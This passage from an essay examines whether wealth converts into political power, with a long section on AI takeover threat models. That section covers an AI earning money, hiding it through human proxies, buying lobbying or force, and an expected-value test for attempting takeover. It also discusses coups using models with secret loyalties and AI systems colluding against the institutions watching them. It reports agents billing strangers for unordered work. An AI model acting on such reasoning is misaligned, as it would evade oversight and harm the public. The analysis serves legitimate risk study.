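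Three days later Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Anthropic presented evidence that these measures would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism. But Hegseth had also blacklisted Anthropic under another law, and a different court reviews decisions made under that law. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld that blacklisting two to one. The majority accepted Hegseth's argument that heavily restricted models might shut down during a military operation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

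Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the government's position by arguing that the military cannot rely on a critical supplier that keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

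That argument is stronger against SpaceX than against Anthropic. SpaceX can slow a terminal on the battlefield, but Lin found that Anthropic cannot see, change or shut down a model once it is running on the military's systems. Anthropic's two restrictions existed only as promises in a contract. The department's lawyers later put more weight on the risk that Anthropic might tamper with future versions, but the military could test those versions before using them.

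### Defending a fortune and running a country

In *Oligarchy* (2011), the political scientist Jeffrey Winters distinguished defending wealth from ruling. He argued that the very rich share an interest in keeping what they own, which means protecting their property from seizure and their income from taxes. Where no state protects their property, they arm themselves or take part in government. Where one ruler protects it, as Suharto did in Indonesia, they keep it on his terms. Where courts protect it reliably, they can leave governing to others and concentrate on reducing their taxes, using lawyers, accountants and lobbyists.

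The election results of 2026 fit this distinction. California's billionaires helped defeat a tax on themselves, while Musk could not get his candidate into the Senate. *The Secret IRS Files* (ProPublica, 2021), based on leaked tax records, found that the 25 richest Americans paid $13.6 billion in federal income tax between 2014 and 2018, while their wealth grew by $401 billion. Most of that growth was in shares they had not sold, and American law has long taxed such gains only on sale, so political influence does not explain the whole gap.

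Winters's theory explains less about Fox News and Starlink. Murdoch did not need to change presidential elections to keep his fortune, and Musk's decision about Crimea did nothing to protect his. Ownership can give people a say in matters unrelated to their wealth, but only where others depend on what they own, so Musk could use Starlink to deny Ukraine a connection but not to choose its generals.

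### When do owners win?

Owners are safer if they can leave the country, but their assets also have to be out of the state's reach. Leonid Nevzlin, a partner of Khodorkovsky, moved to Israel in 2003 and stayed free even after a Russian court sentenced him in absentia to life in prison, but the oil wells remained in Russia. Many of Alwaleed's investments were abroad, but he was in Riyadh, where officials could hold him until he signed. An international tribunal awarded Yukos's main shareholders $50 billion in 2014, but Russia has refused to pay, and they have spent years pursuing its property in other countries.

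Owners are also better able to resist a state that has no substitute for what they provide. The US government had no comparable replacement for SpaceX in 2025, which is probably why Trump did not carry out his threat. By contrast, Rosneft could run Yukos's wells, and Ant's payment app kept working after Ma lost control. Hegseth told Anthropic that his department had many other vendors, but Anthropic was not entirely replaceable. Only weeks after the ban, the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use its new model, Mythos, according to news reports that Lin cites.

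A government that seizes one fortune may lead other investors to expect to lose more of their own returns. Chinese technology companies lost more than $1 trillion in market value during the campaign that began with Ant. As growth slowed, officials began courting entrepreneurs again, and in February 2025 Ma attended a meeting with President Xi Jinping. But seizures do not always keep investors away. Foreign direct investment in Russia grew about ninefold between 2003 and 2008, because rising oil prices made the country attractive despite what had happened to Yukos.

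Independent courts protect an owner who cannot leave and whom the state could replace. They are less reliable when a government appeals to national security, as Anthropic's defeat in Washington illustrates. Even so, Lin's earlier injunction blocked the broadest measures against the company for more than five months before her final ruling. Khodorkovsky, by contrast, was in a Moscow jail awaiting his verdict while the government sold his company.

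## Could an AI system with a fortune turn it into power?

Several influential arguments about the dangers of advanced AI include a stage where an AI system becomes rich. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed six abilities that could help a system far cleverer than people take control of the world. One was economic productivity, which would let it earn money and buy influence, services and computers.

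In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky (2022) argued that systems no cleverer than people could also defeat humanity, because there could be so many of them. He estimated that whoever built the first such system could use the computers that trained it to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. The copies could make money by trading or inventing things, and pay for computers to run more copies. They could also recruit people to hold property for them, and that property would look like anyone else's.

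The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) defined power as whatever helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of goals. Money fits this definition, so an AI system with almost any ambitious goal would have some reason to acquire it.

Gaining power through money takes four steps. The AI must earn a fortune, keep control of it, and spend it on influence or armed force. That influence or force must then withstand the people who oppose the AI.

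Bostrom and Karnofsky both imagined AI systems that break into computers and develop new weapons as well as make money. A system that could defeat armies would not need to win over politicians. The limits on converting money into power therefore matter most for an AI that is good at earning money but still depends on people for much of what it wants.

### Does a richer AI mean weaker people?

An AI could become very rich without taking anything from anyone. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) points out that the argument uses "power" in two senses. Carlsmith defines it as the power to do things, while Dahl defines it as power over other people. A researcher who gets rich by curing cancer can do more than before, but the cured patients can also do more.

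Bales distinguishes three ways people could lose. AI systems could gain illegitimate control over what people do, leave them unable to build decent lives, or take over the decisions that shape civilisation. An AI that hired thousands of people would direct their work, but they might live better than before. Philosophers disagree about whether that would count as domination, since the AI would be paying the workers for its own purposes rather than for their benefit.

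How much people lose depends partly on the AI's goal. A system that has to advise on one share trade within the next minute needs few resources. But one that tries to make as much money as possible, with no limit on time or method, can always use more resources and might treat even minor human interference as a threat.

The answer also depends on whether force works better than trade. An AI that attacks people risks retaliation, and those people would have other AI systems to help them. If it pays them instead, it gets their work and gives them a reason not to shut it down.

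Bales adds that an AI would want control over people only if its abilities fell within a certain range, which he calls the Goldilocks zone. A weaker AI could not get control, and a much stronger one would have little use for human workers and little to fear from them. He is unsure whether any system would fall within it. A much stronger AI could still ruin people by taking the land, energy and materials they need.

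Bales concludes that the argument that people would lose control is fairly strong if Bostrom's assumptions hold, but that the arguments for those assumptions are speculative. His distinction also allows for people to lose control peacefully. If AI systems came to own most of the world's resources through honest trade, people might live comfortably but have little say over the future.

### What AI agents earn on their own

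When AI systems have run real businesses unaided, they have mostly lost money. On 30 November 2026 Andon Labs, a company that tests AI by putting it in charge of businesses, had three leading models start five online businesses each. Each business got $1,000, a bank account, a debit card and a way to take payments. The models chose what to sell, such as same-day funeral programmes. All 15 businesses lost between $18 and $503, according to the company's *Make Me a Million-Bench*.

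*AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the agents took in $825.91 from 12 sales but lost $2,742 in total, not counting the cost of running the models. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the sales but spent so much on advertising that it lost an average of $203 per business. GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but came first because it spent so little, losing only $89 per business.

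The startup Bottleneck Labs had earlier given seven agents $300, a computer and 72 hours each. The agents sent 2,797 emails, attracted 11 genuine visitors and earned nothing from customers, according to the startup's *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026). The test cost about $3,200, mostly for running the models. Two of the agents billed strangers a total of $12,431 for work nobody had ordered.

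In Stockholm, an agent based on Google's Gemini ran a café with human baristas. It arranged the electricity, advertised for staff and got a permit for outdoor seating. But in about four weeks the café made $5,700 in sales, while the agent spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that the agent ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used.

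These tests were too short to show whether the businesses would eventually have made a profit. Few human founders make one in three days, and the café had setup costs. Andon Labs also banned its agents from making sales pitches to strangers, as many new businesses do.

Agents do better in simulations, where they don't have to win over real customers. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, GPT-6 Astra ended a simulated year of running a vending machine business with about $15,500 in the bank on average. But *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five agents on managing 20 simulated machines for 180 days, and four did worse than a simple set of restocking rules.

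One likely reason is that small mistakes add up. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) explains that agents build on their own earlier output, so an early error can spoil later work. An agent that gets each decision right 99 percent of the time has only a 13 percent chance of making 200 decisions without a mistake. Models fall short outside shops too. Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models given real tasks from the research group Epoch AI met the standard the group sets for its employees.

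Models are improving quickly, so an agent may soon run a small business at a profit. But turning $1,000 into $10 billion takes just over 23 doublings. An agent that doubled its money every month would get there in about two years, if it didn't run out of customers or profitable trades first.

One AI became rich mostly through gifts. In 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posted on X. The chatbot then promoted a joke cryptocurrency, and people sent it tokens worth millions of dollars at their peak. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, had to look after the money.

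### Who would own the money?

No country treats an AI system as a legal person, meaning an entity that can own property, make contracts and sue. The accounts that agents use belong to people or companies, who can close them. When strangers complained about the invoices, Bottleneck Labs cancelled them and stopped the agents.

An AI could ask a sympathetic person to hold its fortune, as Karnofsky suggests, but that person could simply keep it. The AI would have the same problem as someone who hires soldiers for a coup, because no court would enforce the bargain. If the person holding $10 billion valued a dollar next year at 90 cents today, the AI would have to pay them at least $1 billion a year to make honesty worth more than theft. It could pay less if the holder expected the fortune to keep growing or believed in the AI's cause.

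Companies are legal persons, so some lawyers have asked whether an AI could control one without any people involved. Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, argued in 2014 that existing law might allow this. In his example, the founder of a limited liability company binds it to follow a program's decisions and then leaves, so the company has no members. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), Lynn LoPucki argued that governments would struggle to prevent such companies because states and countries compete to register them. The lawyer Matthew Scherer disputed Bayern's reading of the statutes.

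Even if Bayern is right, the company would need a bank. American banks generally have to identify a person who controls a company before they open an account for it. A court or a state government could also dissolve the company once its arrangement became known.

Idaho ruled out legal personhood for AI in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, and Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill by 94 to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). The article calls such laws premature because they close the question permanently while research on AI cognition continues.

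The Ohio bill would also stop AI systems from owning property or holding a leadership position in a business, according to the Ohio Legislative Service Commission's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025). *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) describes a planned bill that would also stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability.

Delaware, where a large share of American companies are registered, is considering a law that would let AI agents manage companies as a test (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*). *This US state wants to let AI set up and run* (Cawley, 2026) describes a state plan that would let AI start and run an entire business with only one human.

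An AI without legal personhood can't own a fortune, but it can control one in practice if the owner accepts its every recommendation. No law requires owners to judge those recommendations independently. However, the owner can still change their mind, and the state has an identifiable person to sue or arrest.

### What would $10 billion a year buy?

Suppose an AI gets through the first two steps and has $10 billion a year to spend. The table compares this with the cost of various kinds of influence and force. The election figure is half the spending OpenSecrets projects for the two years up to the 2026 vote, and the lobbying budget is roughly that of the biggest spenders in Washington.

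| What the money could pay for | Cost per year | How far $10 billion goes |
|---|---|---|
| All US federal election spending | $6 billion | 1.7 times over |
| One of the largest US lobbying budgets | $80 million | 125 such budgets |
| A private infantry battalion at war | $99 million | 101 battalions |
| Estonia's armed forces | $1.5 billion | Nearly 7 times over |
| Poland's armed forces | $38 billion | 26 percent of the cost |
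| US armed forces | $1 trillion | 1 percent of the cost |

The AI could outspend every candidate, party and outside group in the United States combined. But it could not legally donate, and federal law forbids people to donate in someone else's name. So a human ally would have to own and donate the money, and would face the same limits as any other billionaire who spends on elections.

Lobbying looks more promising, especially for a favour that few people would notice or oppose. The AI might want faster permits for data centres, or a small change to the rules on who can run a company. Kang estimates that $3 million of unopposed lobbying slightly raises a policy's chance of passing. An AI with thousands of times that much could pursue many small legal changes at once, which together might give it considerable freedom.

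Force also looks cheap in the table, but a hundred private battalions would still need a state to host and protect them. The soldiers might also see no reason to obey an employer that cannot own anything.

### Cheaper persuasion

AI might weaken some of these limits, including the cost of changing people's minds. *The Levers of Political Persuasion* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports experiments in which almost 77,000 British adults talked with 19 AI models about 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade increased its persuasiveness by as much as 51 percent, and telling it how to argue increased it by as much as 27 percent. Using a bigger model or tailoring the message to each person helped less. The most effective methods led the models to make more factual claims, but a larger share of those claims were false.

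*Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) studied chatbot persuasion in real elections. Before the 2024 US presidential election, talking to a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved Trump supporters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That was about four times the effect of video advertisements that other researchers had tested in the two previous elections. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved supporters of opposing candidates by about 10 points.

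People in these experiments had agreed to talk to a chatbot, but most voters would ignore one that a campaign sent them. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks*, therefore included the cost of getting voters' attention. They found that chatbots were about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements once people were using them. They estimated that persuading a voter would cost $48 to $74 with chatbots and $100 with ordinary campaigning, but that ordinary campaigning is much easier to expand.

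These estimates come from surveys and simulations, so they are not comparable with the earlier figures of $380 to $2,800 per vote in House races. If AI reduced the House costs in the same proportion, the $5.7 million that a challenger in the 51–49 district would need on Levitt's estimate would fall to between $2.7 million and $4.2 million. That saving would be useful to a campaign but would mean little to a billionaire, and the opponent could also use chatbots.

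A company whose chatbot people already use every day does not have to pay for their attention. It could slant the chatbot's answers slightly for years, much as the owner of a news channel can slant its coverage, though users might leave if they noticed. This kind of influence comes from ownership, so an outsider with $10 billion could not easily buy it.

### Soldiers without wages

AI might also remove the risk that hired soldiers disobey. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) points out that anyone who seizes power has always needed help from many soldiers and officials, who could refuse. It argues that AI systems might do their work instead.

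The three researchers describe several ways this could happen. A head of government could order the military to build AI systems that obey only him. A developer could give its models secret loyalties, which would remain when armies and government agencies started using the models. A few people in a company or government could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a coup or carry out cyberattacks.

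In the earlier example of hired soldiers, an employer with $10 billion to protect had to pay $500 million a year to keep them loyal. Robots don't have to be paid to stay loyal, but their owner has to trust whoever writes and updates their software. If someone buys 10,000 armed robots, the manufacturer may still be able to switch them off, or a government may be able to order it to. The owner would depend on the manufacturer much as Ukraine's army depends on SpaceX for Starlink.

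Automated force therefore seems likely to help people who already control an army or an AI company more than people who only have money. An outsider would still need a government's permission to buy the weapons. An AI acting for itself might not need to buy weapons if armies had already put it in charge of theirs, but then its power would not come from its fortune.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that military AI systems refuse illegal orders, that outsiders check models for secret loyalties, and that armies buy from several developers. Buying from several developers resembles the old practice of dividing an army, but it protects a country less if the systems can coordinate with one another.

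### A company the size of a state

Private fortunes are small beside the budgets of large states, but AI might change that. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes a future in which a few AI companies control much of the world's capacity for mental work. Governments exempt these companies from ordinary rules because they want growth desperately and fear falling behind other countries. The companies then absorb other industries, such as energy and logistics, and can punish a country by cutting off its access to AI, which Carvalho compares to a national strike.

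He presents this as an unlikely but extreme possibility. The companies would have much less power if rivals could copy their best models cheaply. He also expects them to become partly public and join the security state, so it is unclear whether they would control governments or the other way round.

A company would have to grow enormously to match the American government, since federal spending is roughly ten times the yearly sales of the largest American companies. It would also owe more in taxes as it grew, unless it could avoid them. Size alone is not enough either, since Parliament was still able to take away the East India Company's army.

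### Rivals, hostility and seizure

An AI that tried to turn its fortune into power would probably face opponents who also had AI. Banks could use AI to look for suspicious accounts, and competing companies would have reason to expose an AI that did this. People in one industry can have opposite aims, as when two AI-industry networks spent against each other over Alex Bores.

Karnofsky doubts that a balance of power would protect people. If AI systems had more in common with each other than with their owners, the systems that banks and police relied on might help the AI that those institutions were looking for. His conclusion depends on AI systems being willing and able to coordinate, and on nobody noticing in time. If each system had its own goals, some might advance theirs more by reporting the others.

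Politicians would also have little to gain from defending an AI that secretly owned a fortune. The 94–2 vote in Oklahoma suggests that hardly any of them want to give AI systems legal rights. An official who took an AI's money, even through an intermediary, would risk a worse scandal than one who took a billionaire's.

The state could also seize the money. Khodorkovsky could hire lawyers and appeal to foreign courts, but an AI would have no legal right to its fortune. Karnofsky responds that the AI could build up enough weapons and human allies to make governments hesitate to attack, as many small countries do. But the AI would need to keep its money safe long enough to pay for them, and governments can take money more easily than weapons or allies.

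An AI that understood these risks might decide not to try. If it chose whatever it expected to turn out best, it would make the attempt only when

pT + (1 − p)F > B

Here p is the AI's chance of success, T is how much it values success, F is how much it values the outcome of failure, and B is how much it values what it can achieve by obeying the law. Suppose T is 100, F is zero and B is 40. The AI would try only if its chance of success were above 40 percent. Becoming rich legally would raise B, so the AI would have more to lose. But a system with unlimited ambitions might value success at 10,000, and then a chance above 0.4 percent would be enough.

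### People who own AI

The owners of AI companies do not face the first two obstacles. They already have money, and the law protects their claim to it. They can donate, lobby and hire people openly, and they have reputations and allies. If AI increases the power that money can buy, they will benefit long before an AI acting for itself does.

Some people expect that an AI system could turn a fortune into power. Money is currently hard to turn into excellent work because talented people are rare and hard to recognise, and many care about things other than pay. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX, and it had more money for most of its history, but SpaceX is far ahead. AI systems that could do the work of a researcher or lawyer would be easier to hire, because anyone who could pay for the computers could run as many copies as they liked.

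On this view, people without capital would also lose much of their influence. A government listens to workers partly because they pay taxes, can go on strike and may have to defend the country. If machines did the work and the fighting, the government would have less reason to educate people or keep them content. The rich could then keep their position permanently, because nobody could overtake them through talent and hard work.

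Others doubt that today's owners would remain dominant. European landowners entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the wealth and much of the political power, but factories and railways created new fortunes, many of which went to newcomers. Land had been the safest form of wealth for centuries, and its owners often did not understand the businesses that were replacing it. AI could likewise make new kinds of property more valuable than the shares and buildings rich people own now.

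An owner's share of all wealth can also shrink while the owner gets richer. Suppose today's owners keep 99 percent of their share each time the economy doubles. After 69 doublings, they would still have about half their original share. If they kept only 90 percent each time, they would have less than half after seven doublings. The share they lost would go to new companies or, if the law allowed it, to AI systems that owned money.

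The comparison with landowners is imperfect. Britain's aristocrats lost power partly because they missed out on the railways, but also because more people got the vote and cheap American grain reduced their rents. Some profited from coal or city land, and the Duke of Westminster is still one of the richest people in Britain. Today's rich can also spread their money over thousands of companies far more easily than a nineteenth-century duke could, although ordinary investors often cannot buy shares in the most promising new ones.

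The two views are compatible, because money could become more powerful while moving to different people. Keeping control may be the greater difficulty for owners, since shareholders already know much less about a company than its managers do. If AI systems ran a company faster than anyone could follow, the owners would keep their votes and dividends but might approve decisions they did not understand.

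*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) extends this worry from owners to everyone. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and take part. As AI takes over these roles, that reason weakens, and changes in each area make changes in the others harder to resist. For example, companies that rely on AI gain money and political influence, and use both to oppose rules that would slow AI adoption. This can happen without any AI seizing power or wanting it. Owners may be unable to stop it, because any company that insists on human decisions could lose to competitors that don't.

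The argument is weaker if voters can keep control of the state without being economically useful. Oil states are a partial test, because their governments can fund themselves from a resource that takes few workers to extract. Many are autocracies. Norway has stayed democratic, but it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil in 1969, and it still depends on its citizens to staff the government and defend the country.
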